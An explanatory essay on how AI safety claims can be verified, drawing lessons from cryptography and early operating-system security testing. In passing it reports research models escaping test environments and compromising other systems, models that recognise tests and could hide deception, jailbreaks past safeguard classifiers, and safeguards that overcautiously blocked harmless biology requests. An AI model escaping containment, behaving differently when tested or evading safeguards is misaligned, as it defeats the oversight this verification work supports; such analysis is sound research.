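# Verification of AI safety claims through testing, red-teaming and external review

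## What it means to verify a safety claim

Verifying an AI safety claim means checking, with evidence, whether what a developer says about a system's safety is true. Companies that build large AI models publish long documents with each release, describing how much the model could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network, how well its protections hold, and whether it deceives its users. Governments, customers and the public rely on these statements but have few ways of checking them. Computer security has faced the same problem for much longer. Its practitioners do not call a cipher or a network secure until competent people have tried hard to break it and failed, and much current work on AI is an attempt to apply the same standard.

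### The terms

A safety claim is a developer's statement that a system, safeguard or practice keeps some harm below a stated level. It usually concerns a model's capabilities, safeguards or alignment.

A capability claim is about what a model can or cannot do, such as that it cannot carry out a given kind of cyberattack. In 2026, for example, the American company Anthropic judged that its model Claude Mythos 5 fell short of the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons, but conceded that this was "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

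A safeguard claim is a claim that a protection holds against people trying to defeat it. The protection may be training that teaches the model to refuse, or a classifier, which is a separate AI system that screens requests. Anthropic made a safeguard claim about a later model, Claude Fable 5.1, when it wrote that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak (a jailbreak is a way around a model's safeguards). The strength of that claim depends on how hard people had looked for such a jailbreak.

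An alignment claim is about what a model tends to do or aim at when nobody is steering it towards harm. Examples include claims that a model does not lie about having finished a task or does not switch off the software that monitors it. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use, makes such claims hard to check. Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, warns that a model that can both deceive and recognise a test could look harmless in evaluations and act differently after release.

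A single sentence can mix these types of claim. Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 performs about as well on cyberattack tests as an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The claim is worded as one about capability, but the score depends on a safeguard, because Fable 5's classifiers detect cyber requests and hand them to Opus 4.8. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, according to the launch announcement, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), and Mythos 5 scores far ahead of Opus 4.8. Anyone who got past the classifiers would have the abilities of Mythos 5, so the claim holds only if the classifiers work.

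An evaluation is a planned test that measures a model's abilities or behaviour on a set of tasks or scenarios. In red-teaming, skilled people or programs try to make a system fail, to find flaws before others do. This produces a list of failures, and a short list may mean either that the system is sound or that the red team was weak. External review is any examination of a developer's claims, evidence or practices by people outside the company. An audit is an external review against stated claims or standards, usually with access to non-public information. A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Evaluations, red-teaming and audits can all supply that evidence.

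*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes outside inspection of the leading AI companies. It distinguishes evaluation, which measures or characterises some property, from verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true. A test score therefore can't verify anything until someone has stated the claim it is supposed to establish.

### Why security asks for demonstration

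Good average performance is a sensible goal in much of engineering and in most AI research. A system that transcribes 99.9% of words correctly is excellent, and nobody is hunting for the remaining 0.1%. In security, attackers do look for the rare failures. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) describes two separate ways in which safety research differs from ordinary AI research. It has to show what a system cannot be made to do rather than what it can do, and it has to bound the worst case rather than report the average. On this view, the 0.1% of cases that failed carry more information than the score.

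*Why Information Security is Hard*, a 2001 paper by the Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson, illustrates the attacker's advantage with invented numbers. In his example, a large program contains 1,000,000 bugs, and a tester needs an average of 1,000,000,000 hours to find any particular one. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one bug a year (1,000 × 1,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000). The defender has the source code, dozens of PhDs and 10,000,000 hours of testing a year. Anderson calculates that the defender will find 100,000 bugs, with a 10% chance that the attacker's bug is among them, but his arithmetic is wrong, and those hours give about 10,000 bugs and a chance of about 1%.

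The model assumes that every bug is equally hard to find and that the two sides search independently. Real attackers and defenders probably both try the obvious things first, so they will find more of the same bugs than the model predicts. Anderson also mentions that defenders may do better if one fix removes a whole class of bugs, or if designers keep the security-critical part small enough to search completely. A complete search is hard to picture for a general-purpose AI model, whose possible inputs and outputs are, as Navaie notes, effectively unbounded. The defender also can't count on the attacker not knowing the design, a point security engineers trace to Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883.

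Designers are also badly placed to find their own mistakes, because they test for the failures they thought of, and they have mostly guarded against those already. Brundage and colleagues add that a company's desire to ship can put pressure on its safety staff to narrow a test or sign off early. They cite pre-release testing by British and American government institutes, which found problems that developers then fixed. Because these are cases where outsiders found something, they don't show how much outsiders miss.

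A breach may also leave no trace, since a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place. Anderson observes that an intelligence agency gets credit for breaking into foreign systems, but its superiors will probably never learn of foreign break-ins at home. A clean record can therefore mean good security or poor detection. Outsiders face a similar problem with AI companies. *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz's 2026 editorial in *Science*, discusses disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that research models had got out of their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz credits the companies for reporting this, but nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified what had happened.

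Buyers cannot see how secure a product is. Anderson explains the consequence with the economist George Akerlof's model of a used-car market. In it, 100 good cars are worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones are worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers who assume even odds offer $2,000. No owner of a good car will sell at that price, so only bad cars come to market, and when buyers notice, the price drops to $1,000. Brundage and colleagues see the same danger in AI, where a careless developer can make claims similar to a cautious one's while spending less on safety. Certification is the usual remedy, but Anderson distrusts it when the vendor chooses and pays the certifier, because the vendor then has an incentive to pick the most lenient one.

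### Who has to show what

The burden of proof determines what happens to a model when evidence about its safety is inadequate. If the burden is on the developer, the model stays unreleased or restricted until there is adequate evidence that it is safe. If it is on everyone else, the developer can release the model and keep it available until someone shows that it is dangerous. Evidence about a new model is nearly always incomplete, so the choice of who bears the burden decides many cases before anyone reviews the test results.

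Anderson compares banks in four countries. When an American customer disputed a cash-machine withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong, whereas customers in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless, and epidemics of fraud followed. American banks suffered much less fraud and spent less on security, because they spent it better. The four countries differ in many other ways, so the comparison is suggestive at most, but the mechanism is plausible because the American banks paid when the machines failed and were able to fix them.

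Navaie would place a heavy burden of proof on anyone who claims an AI system is safe. Some of the feared harms are irreversible, so people can't wait to learn from them after they happen, and the standard of evidence should rise with the severity of the possible failure. Commercial aviation works this way, with a design target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Navaie offers that figure only as an analogy, since AI has neither the accident statistics nor the well-defined failure modes needed to make such a figure meaningful.

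A burden of proof can also be impossible to meet. Navaie accepts that no finite set of tests can show a general-purpose system to be safe in every circumstance, so a rule that required such proof would be a ban. Caution that stops short of a ban can also obstruct legitimate use. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that blocked almost all questions about biology. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that harmless requests triggered them and that some users' sessions stopped in the middle of a task.

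Leaving the burden with outsiders creates a different problem, because the developer holds most of the evidence they would need. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes evaluators as subordinates who depend on the companies for access and "de facto help with their PR". That is too sweeping, since outside testers have got companies to change their models before release, but evaluators do depend on the companies.

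A more workable division of responsibility is for the developer to make a definite claim and provide evidence for it, and for critics to show a definite failure that others can reproduce. This fits Navaie's suggestion, borrowed from the philosopher Karl Popper, that a safety claim is a conjecture that has to survive severe tests. The approach only works if the claim is definite enough that a test could show it to be false.

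### Rewriting a vague claim

A developer could defend the claim "the model refuses dangerous biological requests" after almost any failure by saying that the user was unusual, the version was old, or the request was not really dangerous.

A claim about what a model refuses needs to specify which users it covers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model under two names. Anyone may use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations in biomedical research can apply for Mythos. A claim about what "the model" refuses can therefore be true for the public but, by design, false for a verified laboratory.

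The claim also doesn't specify how much effort an attacker makes. A plain question from a curious student and a month of work by a determined group are different tests. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, July 2026) reported that a new classifier blocked one known jailbreak technique "in over 99% of cases". This claim is much better than most because it includes a number and specifies what the number applies to, but it covers only one technique. And if a method fails 99% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who tries it 100 times has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). It therefore matters a great deal whether the developer notices and closes the account early, say by the fortieth attempt.

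Whether a safety claim is true can depend on which version of the system is tested. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers less than three weeks of work on an OpenAI model before its release in November. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested variants of the same underlying model with different safeguards. An early variant with the external classifiers switched off rarely refused a set of biological misuse requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every one. Variants with the full production safeguards refused throughout, so the claim that "the model refuses" was always true of the product, but until the update it was false of the model without its classifiers.

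The date of a test also matters, because the system can change afterwards. Constantin reports that Anthropic rewrote the rules for Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026, and that the number of biology requests it diverted fell by about 85%. A test from July would no longer have described the system in use. The word "refuses" also needs care, because Fable 5 passed the diverted requests to an older, less capable model rather than turning them away.

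Verification still requires measuring the failure rate and the rate of false alarms, since a model that refused everything would satisfy the original claim. Averages can hide large differences between users. Anthropic stated at launch that Fable 5's safeguards came on in fewer than 5% of sessions, but a biologist could still trigger them with nearly every question.

The British government's AI Security Institute has published a procedure for this kind of repair. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* begin by turning a usage rule ("users are not allowed to" do some harmful thing) into a requirement on the safeguards (they must prevent users from doing it), and then by adding the threat actors the developer has in mind and any assumptions. Such a statement of who might cause the failure, with which abilities, access and effort, is a threat model. Applied to the biology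 sentence, with numbers invented for illustration, the result might read:

> From 1 December until the model or its classifiers next change, version X, as released to the public, gives a usable answer to fewer than 1 in 1,000 plainly worded requests for help with a fixed list of prohibited biological tasks. Five testers with doctorates in biology and experience breaking safeguards get no usable answer on any of those tasks in 100 hours each, using ordinary paid accounts. The same version declines or diverts fewer than 1 in 50 ordinary questions from biology students and doctors. Outside reviewers hold the list and judge the answers.

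Each sentence can now be shown to be false: the first by a sample of plain requests, the second by red-teaming, and the third by a sample of innocent questions. The claim is also far weaker than the one it replaces, because it does not cover a well-funded group working for a year or tasks missing from the list. Anyone worried about those cases can see that they are excluded and ask for a further claim. The institute also recommends regular reassessment, because new jailbreaks can undo a result that was sound at release.

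### Which evidence answers which question

Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, suggests asking what exactly someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the test supports the claim. The most common error is making a claim that the test doesn't support. For example, solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems shows that a model can solve such problems, but concluding that it reasons like an expert mathematician requires other evidence. Safety claims go wrong in the same way when a developer supports them with the wrong kind of evidence.

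| Kind of evidence | The question it answers |
|---|---|
| Theory and proof | What could any amount of testing establish, and which guarantees are possible at all? |
| Evaluation | How does this version behave on these tasks, under these conditions? |
| Red-teaming | Can people with a stated skill, access and amount of time make the system fail? |
| Controlled experiments, in which researchers plant a flaw in a model and others look for it | Would this method of checking notice a problem if there were one? |
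| External review and audit | Do the developer's internal records and systems match its public statements? |
| Published records and incidents | What has gone wrong in practice, and did earlier claims hold up? |
| Studies of organisations | Do the people who produce and check the evidence have reasons to soften it? |

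## The record of cryptography

Cryptographers have tested security claims by attacking ciphers for longer than almost anyone else has tested claims this way. A cipher is a procedure for scrambling a message so that only someone who holds a secret value, the key, can read it. For centuries most designers kept the procedure secret too, and vouched for its strength themselves. Outsiders have since obtained enough of these secret procedures to compare them with ciphers whose designers published the full procedure and invited attack.

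### Why security should rest on the key

In January 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a linguist who taught German in Paris, complained in *La cryptographie militaire* that French professors were recommending ciphers for wartime use that a moderately experienced codebreaker could solve in under an hour. He described a coded telegram that reached the war ministry one Sunday during the Russo-Turkish war, when the head of the cipher office was away. The minister did not know the key, so he asked his son, a staff officer, to try to read the message without it. His son succeeded within a few hours.

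Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a military cipher. The famous one is that the system must not need secrecy and could fall into enemy hands without harm. Kerckhoffs used "system" to mean the tables, codebooks and machines, as opposed to the key. Every officer who sends or reads coded messages needs the system, so the enemy could capture it in any battle where one of them fights, even if nobody turns traitor. If the messages are safe only while the system is secret, one capture exposes all of them and the army has to produce and distribute a new system, whereas if only the key has to be secret, the army can change the key. A designer should therefore assume that the enemy has everything except the key.

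Gantmann and Akhawe point out in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* that people often forget the requirement that users be able to change the key at will. Kerckhoffs thought this essential but warned armies not to count on being able to do it in the middle of a long campaign.

The principle requires designers to plan as if the enemy had the design, but it does not require them to publish it. The argument for publishing is that more people will look for flaws. Kerckhoffs also favoured publication, and he described how to break ciphers then in use because France's enemies could exploit the same weaknesses.

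Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory, made the same assumption in a 1949 paper, *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*. Citizendium's *Kerckhoffs' Principle* gives his version as "The enemy knows the system." Shannon then asked how much protection a key can provide. A cipher has perfect secrecy if every possible message remains exactly as likely after the enemy intercepts the scrambled text as it was before. For any intercepted text, each possible message must have a key that would have turned it into that text, or the enemy could rule the message out. Those keys must all be different, because the recipient could not tell two messages apart if the same key turned both into the same text. Perfect secrecy therefore requires at least as many keys as possible messages, so a 1,000-bit message needs a key of about 1,000 bits.

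Such long keys are impractical for most purposes, so nearly all modern ciphers use short ones, and an enemy with unlimited time could try every key. With a 128-bit key, a computer that tried a trillion keys a second would need about 10¹⁹ years. But there may be a faster method, and nobody has been able to prove that a practical cipher of this kind has none. Cryptographers still rely on two ways to gain confidence that Shannon suggested: study the general methods a codebreaker might use and design against them, or build the cipher so that breaking it requires solving a problem already known to be laborious.

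A designer's failure to break his own cipher is weak evidence that it is secure. The American cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote in *Memo to the Amateur Cipher Designer* (1998) that anyone, from a clueless amateur to the best cryptographer, can create a cipher that he himself cannot break. He added that it is difficult to create one that nobody else can break, even after years of analysis. The mistake is an old one. *Invitation to Cybersecurity* quotes the historian David Kahn's observation that many intelligent people have believed they could invent an unbreakable cipher if they just tried.

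### Secret designs that failed on inspection

In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip for encrypting telephone calls. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, designed the chip's cipher, Skipjack, and classified it. Government agencies would keep a copy of each chip's key so police with legal authority could listen in. To reassure the public, the government let five outside experts study Skipjack in secret, and they reported no significant risk that it could be broken by a shortcut.

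In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, published *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*. He had found a flaw outside the Skipjack cipher, in the block of data that was supposed to let the police recover the key. The block's checksum was only 16 bits long, which allows just 65,536 values. A user could make the chip accept a bogus block after less than an hour of automated trying, on average, and then make calls that the police could not decrypt. The experts' published report had dealt with the cipher. Their finding was probably correct, but it did not support the broader claim that Clipper would work as the government intended.

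The MIFARE Classic is a contactless card chip that the Dutch company NXP sold in very large numbers for uses including London's Oyster travel card. NXP kept the chip's cipher secret for more than a decade. In December 2007 Karsten Nohl and Henryk Plötz announced that they had worked out much of the design by examining the chip under a microscope. *Dismantling MIFARE Classic*, a full analysis published in 2008 by a team at Radboud University in Nijmegen, reported recovering a key in less than a second on ordinary hardware, after one or two exchanges with a genuine card reader. NXP went to court to stop the publication and lost. The judge held that any damage would come from the chip's shortcomings, not from the article.

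Kerckhoffs's argument about codebooks applies to these cards. Every passenger carried a copy of the secret cipher, and NXP could not change it in cards it had already sold. The key was also only 48 bits long, a weakness any outside cryptographer would have noticed if the specification had been published.

### DES and AES

IBM developed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) with advice from the NSA, and the US government adopted it in 1977. The algorithm was public, but the reasons for some of its design choices were secret. Critics were suspicious because the key was only 56 bits long and nobody would explain how the designers had chosen the S-boxes, the tables that do much of the scrambling. Some people feared that the NSA had hidden a weakness in them.

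The critics who said the DES key was too short were right. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated in 1977 that a machine costing about $20 million could find a key within a day. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, built a key-finding machine for less than $250,000 and used it to find a key in 56 hours.

Critics who suspected the NSA of weakening the S-boxes in DES seem to have been wrong. Around 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, a powerful technique that tracks how differences between two inputs carry through a cipher. DES resisted it surprisingly well. In 1994 Don Coppersmith of IBM explained that the designers had known about the technique in 1974, had chosen the S-boxes to withstand it, and had kept quiet at the NSA's request. Open researchers had needed some fifteen years to catch up with a secret group. The episode is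 evidence of the NSA's competence, but during those years outsiders could not tell whether the S-boxes had been strengthened or sabotaged.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) chose the successor to DES through a public competition. It announced the competition, for the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), in January 1997 and required entrants to publish complete specifications and the reasoning behind their designs. Fifteen candidates entered the first round in August 1998. A group of cryptographers including Biham, Shamir and Schneier worked out an attack on one of them, Deutsche Telekom's MAGENTA, at the conference where its designers presented it. Others published attacks on LOKI97 and FROG. NIST cut the field to five in August 1999 (MARS, RC6, Rijndael, Serpent and Twofish) and in October 2000 chose Rijndael, designed by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen.

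Many of the people best able to find a flaw had entered ciphers of their own, so they had good reason to examine their rivals' closely. Their published attacks also helped NIST judge how much safety margin each cipher had. AES with a 128-bit key repeats a scrambling step, called a round, 10 times. Researchers test their attacks on versions with fewer rounds, and by 2000 those attacks had reached seven rounds. NIST judged Rijndael's safety margin adequate and Serpent's high, but preferred Rijndael for its overall balance of security, speed and flexibility.

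Twenty-six years later, substantial attacks still reach only about seven rounds. A 2011 attack covers all ten rounds but is only about four times faster than trying every key. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the model Claude Mythos Preview made the best seven-round attack of its type 200 to 800 times faster. The improved attack still requires about 2⁸⁹ operations. The attacker must also first get the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, which would take more than a quadrillion years at a billion messages a second.

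### Open designs that failed

Public scrutiny had found a serious problem in Dual_EC_DRBG before most of its users had heard of it. Encryption software needs unpredictable numbers to make keys, and in June 2006 NIST standardised Dual_EC_DRBG as one of four ways to generate them. Kristian Gjøsteen, a Norwegian cryptographer, had reported that March that its output was not properly random. In August 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed that whoever had chosen two constants in the standard could have kept a secret number that let them predict all later output from a small sample, which was a much more serious flaw.

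NIST left the generator in the standard. It advised people to stop using it only after newspapers reported in September 2013, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had worked to plant a weakness in it. Reuters later reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million under a contract that made the generator the default in one of RSA's products. Open review had found the flaw, but for six years nobody with the power to withdraw the standard acted on the finding.

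SIKE was a method for two parties to agree on a key that not even a quantum computer was supposed to be able to recover. It failed although reviewers had not overlooked any warning. Its underlying idea dated from 2011, and it had been in NIST's competition for post-quantum standards since 2017. NIST advanced it to a fourth round in July 2022. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven in Belgium published an attack that, as Anthropic recalls, broke it completely "in an hour on a laptop". The attack drew on a theorem that the mathematician Ernst Kani had published in 1997. Most of the people who had tried and failed to break SIKE's underlying idea over the previous eleven years had not been using the relevant mathematics.

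Another post-quantum candidate was HAWK, a scheme for digital signatures, which let a computer check that a message or website is authentic. HAWK had survived two rounds of NIST's review over two years when Anthropic published an attack on it in July 2026. Claude Mythos Preview had found the attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000, with guidance from a researcher who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. The attack halves HAWK's effective key length. For HAWK-256, a small version that the designers had offered as a target, it reduced the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions meant for real use remained impractical to attack.

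Doubling HAWK's key size would have restored the lost security, but the scheme's main selling point was efficiency. *Avec deux découvertes majeures, Claude fait tomber un candidat à la cryptographie* (Claessens, 2026) reported that HAWK was out of the competition by 30 July. Anthropic presents this as the process working as intended, since the flaw was found before anyone had deployed the scheme. That is fair, but the two years of review had still missed the flaw.

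In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, said that three or four earlier attacks by other researchers had come very close to Claude's, and a human reached similar results later the same week. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green was struck that Claude had used well-known tools, applying them more thoroughly than anyone before it. He thinks too few people have ever studied the hard problems behind public-key cryptography, including old ones such as RSA, for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain.

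"Survived two years of review" is a poor measure of strength because it doesn't specify how many competent people tried to break the design, how long they spent, or which methods they used. It also loses value when attackers improve, because a design that resisted human experts until 2025 passed an easier test than the one it faces now.

### Does the record favour open design?

The list of secret ciphers that failed is not a fair sample. It omits ciphers that nobody ever broke, because they have no published attack. It also omits ciphers that a foreign intelligence service broke and went on reading, since the service would have every reason to keep that secret. These omissions bias the record in opposite directions, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

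Ross Anderson, whose arithmetic on bugs illustrated the attacker's advantage, also made the best-known theoretical case that openness should make no difference to security. His 2002 paper *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* starts from a standard model of how software improves as testers find and fix its bugs. After t hours of testing, the remaining bugs cause failures at a rate of about K/t per hour, where K is a constant. If secrecy makes every bug λ times harder to find, t hours of testing accomplish only as much as t/λ hours on an open system. The remaining bugs would then cause failures at a rate of λK/t for someone not slowed by secrecy. But secrecy slows attackers by the same factor λ, so they find bugs at a rate of λK/t ÷ λ = K/t, the same as on an open system.

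Suppose, for illustration, that K is 1, testers spend 10,000 hours, and secrecy makes bugs ten times harder to find. On the open system, an attacker finds a bug every 10,000 hours on average. On the closed system, the testers accomplish only what they could in 1,000 hours on the open one, which leaves enough bugs for an attacker at full speed to find one every 1,000 hours. But secrecy also slows the attacker to a tenth of that speed, so finding a bug again takes 10,000 hours on average.

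Anderson offered this as an ideal case, to draw attention to whatever upsets the balance in practice. For example, secrecy may slow only the attackers, because a vendor's own testers can read the design. That advantage lasts until someone works out the design, as Nohl and Plötz did with the MIFARE chip. Attackers can then work at full speed against a product that few people have examined and that the vendor may be unable to fix.

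Openness also changes how much testing a design gets. Anderson's model gives both systems the same amount of testing, t, but academics will spend months attacking a public cipher just to publish the result, and they can't do that with a secret one. Buyers can read the published attacks on an open design, but for a closed one they have to trust the vendor's account of its internal testing.

A better sample would consist of secret ciphers that became public before anyone had broken them. One is Skipjack, which the NSA declassified in 1998. Within months, Biham, Shamir and Alex Biryukov had an attack on 31 of its 32 rounds. The full cipher remains unbroken, although the margin is thin. A single case proves little, but together with DES it suggests that an organisation with a large staff of expert codebreakers can produce a sound cipher in secret. The MIFARE cipher came from a chip maker, which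 had no comparable staff.

How much competent attack a system has faced therefore seems to matter more than openness itself. Openness is the easiest way to attract many competent attackers, and the only way to let outsiders see that the attacks happened. Outsiders also can't rely on competence alone, because the NSA also promoted Dual_EC_DRBG, where it apparently used its skill against users. AI developers keep many details of their safeguards private, and an outsider who reads only the published claim can't tell whether the testing behind it was more like NXP's or the NSA's.

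### What cryptographers accept as evidence

Cryptographers trust a cipher after capable people with a motive to break it have tried for years and failed. The AES specification has hardly changed since 2001, so every failed attack since then is evidence about the same cipher, and Green adds that the NSA has done substantial unpublished testing. AI models and their safeguards change much sooner, as the changes to Fable 5's biology classifier showed. Some of what testers learn will carry over to the next version, but years of failed attacks on earlier versions are weaker evidence that the new one is secure.

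Cryptographers also want a proof that ties the scheme to a stated hard problem, which is Shannon's other suggestion. Such a proof, called a reduction, shows how to turn any method of breaking the scheme into a way of solving the problem. Michael Rabin gave an early example in 1979, a scheme in which forging a signature is as hard as factoring a large number. A reduction does not show that the problem is hard, but it lets attackers concentrate on that problem, and their results then bear on every scheme that depends on it.

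Reductions can also contain mistakes. The encryption method OCB2 had a security proof published in 2004 and became part of an international standard. In 2018 Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu broke it, and the proof turned out to have a gap. Even a correct proof guarantees security only if its underlying assumption holds. In *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, Pimpale (2026) calls the mathematical assumptions behind public-key encryption shaky, and later events have given the argument some support.

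On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by unreleased Claude models, for some of the lattice problems that underlie NIST's post-quantum standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. (A lattice is a regular grid of points in a space with many dimensions.) The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a group of 21 cryptographers, assessed it the same day. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the algorithm's running time grows roughly as n to the power of log n, where n is the size of each structured component. It grows far more slowly than researchers had expected for any attack. But the standards fix n at 256 and gain strength by adding components, and even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break their smallest versions.

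The standards are therefore as safe in practice as they were in October, but the reasons for expecting them to stay safe are weaker. The Hacker News' *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (2026) reports that Anthropic now has less long-term confidence in structured lattices, which these standards use, and more in unstructured ones. CIRG recommends continuing the move to the new standards, because a much smaller quantum computer would be enough to break the systems they replace. It also wants engineers to build systems that let them quickly swap one scheme for another, which extends Kerckhoffs's idea that armies should be able to replace a key to the cipher itself. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, likewise treats this agility as a better measure of readiness than faith in any single algorithm.

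CIRG asked AI companies to report what they tried, which systems resisted, and how much effort they spent on each. Published attacks leave this information out. Anthropic had already supplied part of it by reporting that its search found no better non-quantum attack on any mainstream lattice system.

Successful attacks are often much easier to check. Anyone can run the HAWK code and see whether it recovers a key. But the seven-round AES attack requires too much computation to run, and Anthropic says two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in an idea that the model had produced in a week.

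Researchers sometimes have good reason to withhold the details of a successful attack. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government and were not publishing their methods. The statement endorses the field's usual standard, that "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, defends such careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, since others could make the same discoveries. Shafi Goldwasser won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Withholding the methods gives defenders time to replace the vulnerable systems, but until the details are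 published, the public has only the word of the two companies and the government that there is no immediate threat.

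## The record of software security

A cipher fits on a few pages, and a cryptographer can study all of it. An operating system, the program that runs a computer and keeps its users' files apart, is far larger. Karger and Schell tested one, Multics, for the US Air Force in the early 1970s. Their paper *Thirty Years Later* (2002) puts its core at about 628 kilobytes, which people in the 1970s considered very large. Engineers tested operating systems the way cryptographers tested ciphers, by having skilled people attack them. But the attacks nearly always succeeded, and after each round of repairs nobody could tell how many flaws were left.

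### Tiger teams

Early computers ran one job at a time, so a military site could protect secret work by running it alone. By the late 1960s many people could use one machine at once from separate terminals. The Air Force wanted to keep Top Secret files on machines that people without a clearance also used, because using separate computers for each level of secrecy cost it perhaps an extra $100 million a year. Only the operating system would then prevent uncleared users from reading the files.

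A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, began to study computer security in 1967. Willis Ware of the Rand Corporation edited its report, *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), usually called the Ware report. The task force recommended that a system's design be certified by people who had not designed, built or maintained the system. It also wanted outsiders to carry out some of the tests, and some break-in attempts to be unannounced if the information was sensitive enough. The system would need to be certified again after major changes, after malfunctions and at intervals in between.

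The task force conceded that it was "almost impossible to identify and protect against all possible failure modes". It suggested that certifiers list every part on which security depended, estimate each part's chance of failing, and combine the estimates into one probability for the whole system. This method works for parts that fail at random, but it works badly against an attacker, who can look for the one combination of inputs that makes a part fail and then use it every time.

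A second panel, working for the Air Force, was mainly concerned with attackers. It published its findings as James P. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972). The panel thought the Ware report might even have done harm, because it listed criteria that a secure system must meet but that an insecure one could meet too. Manufacturers had built their controls to contain accidents. Because a shared computer already protected its users from one another's faulty programs, people could easily assume that it was secure. Anderson discusses this mistake in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972).

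By 1972, groups called tiger teams had been trying, with permission, to break into commercial systems and versions of them with added security, and every known team had succeeded. James Anderson's panel nevertheless called the value of tiger teams questionable. The results depended heavily on who was on the team, and fixing every flaw a team found gave no assurance that it had found them all. The panel wrote that if a team failed to break in, the system's security would still be "unknown".

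That last judgement is a little too harsh. When a strong team fails to break a system, the system is more likely to be sound, just as years of failed attacks count in favour of AES. But the panel had no failed attacks to consider, and it also distrusted breaking and patching because the designers had never stated precisely which rules the system was supposed to enforce. Without such a statement, nobody could list the places in the program that needed a control or check that each one had it.

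The panel therefore wanted designers to start with a precise model of the rules and build the system around a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to access data. Attackers must be unable to tamper with it or bypass it, and it must be small enough for people to examine completely. This plan was for future systems. *A Penetration Analysis of the Michigan Terminal System*, by Hebbard, Grosso and colleagues, defends penetration testing as a cost-effective way to improve existing systems until better designs arrive.

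### The Multics evaluation

Multics was the hardest target available, an operating system designed from the start, in 1965, with security as a main goal. Honeywell, which sold it, turned down an Air Force proposal to improve its security because the company considered it secure enough already. Paul Karger and Roger Schell, then Air Force officers, set out to produce evidence that it was not secure enough.

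Paul Karger and Roger Schell tested the security of the Multics operating system for the US Air Force. They bought computer time at MIT and at a Honeywell site in Phoenix, as any customer could, and used no privileged accounts on either system. They broke through the controls, decrypted password files and erased the traces of what they had done. They also planted a trap door, a hidden change that lets anyone who knows a secret input past the controls. Theirs was harmless, but Honeywell shipped it to the Pentagon without noticing. The published 1974 evaluation contained a hint about the trap door, but nobody found it for about a year, until it returned an odd error during a security audit at General Motors.

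Ordinary testing is very unlikely to find a secret trigger by chance. Karger and Schell later called quality testing and authorised hacking "utterly useless" for finding a flaw of this kind. The General Motors audit found their trap door, but only because it malfunctioned.

Karger and Schell found Multics significantly better than other systems of the time. They concluded that the Air Force could use it where every user had at least a Secret clearance, but not where some users had no clearance. The Air Force did not certify Multics as secure. But according to Karger and Schell, Honeywell stated in a press release that the Air Force had found some problems, that all of them were fixed, and that the Air Force now "certified" the system's security.

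Honeywell added security features to Multics, but the rebuilding that Karger and Schell considered essential never happened, because the Air Force ordered an end to the work in August 1976.

### The Orange Book and the Common Criteria

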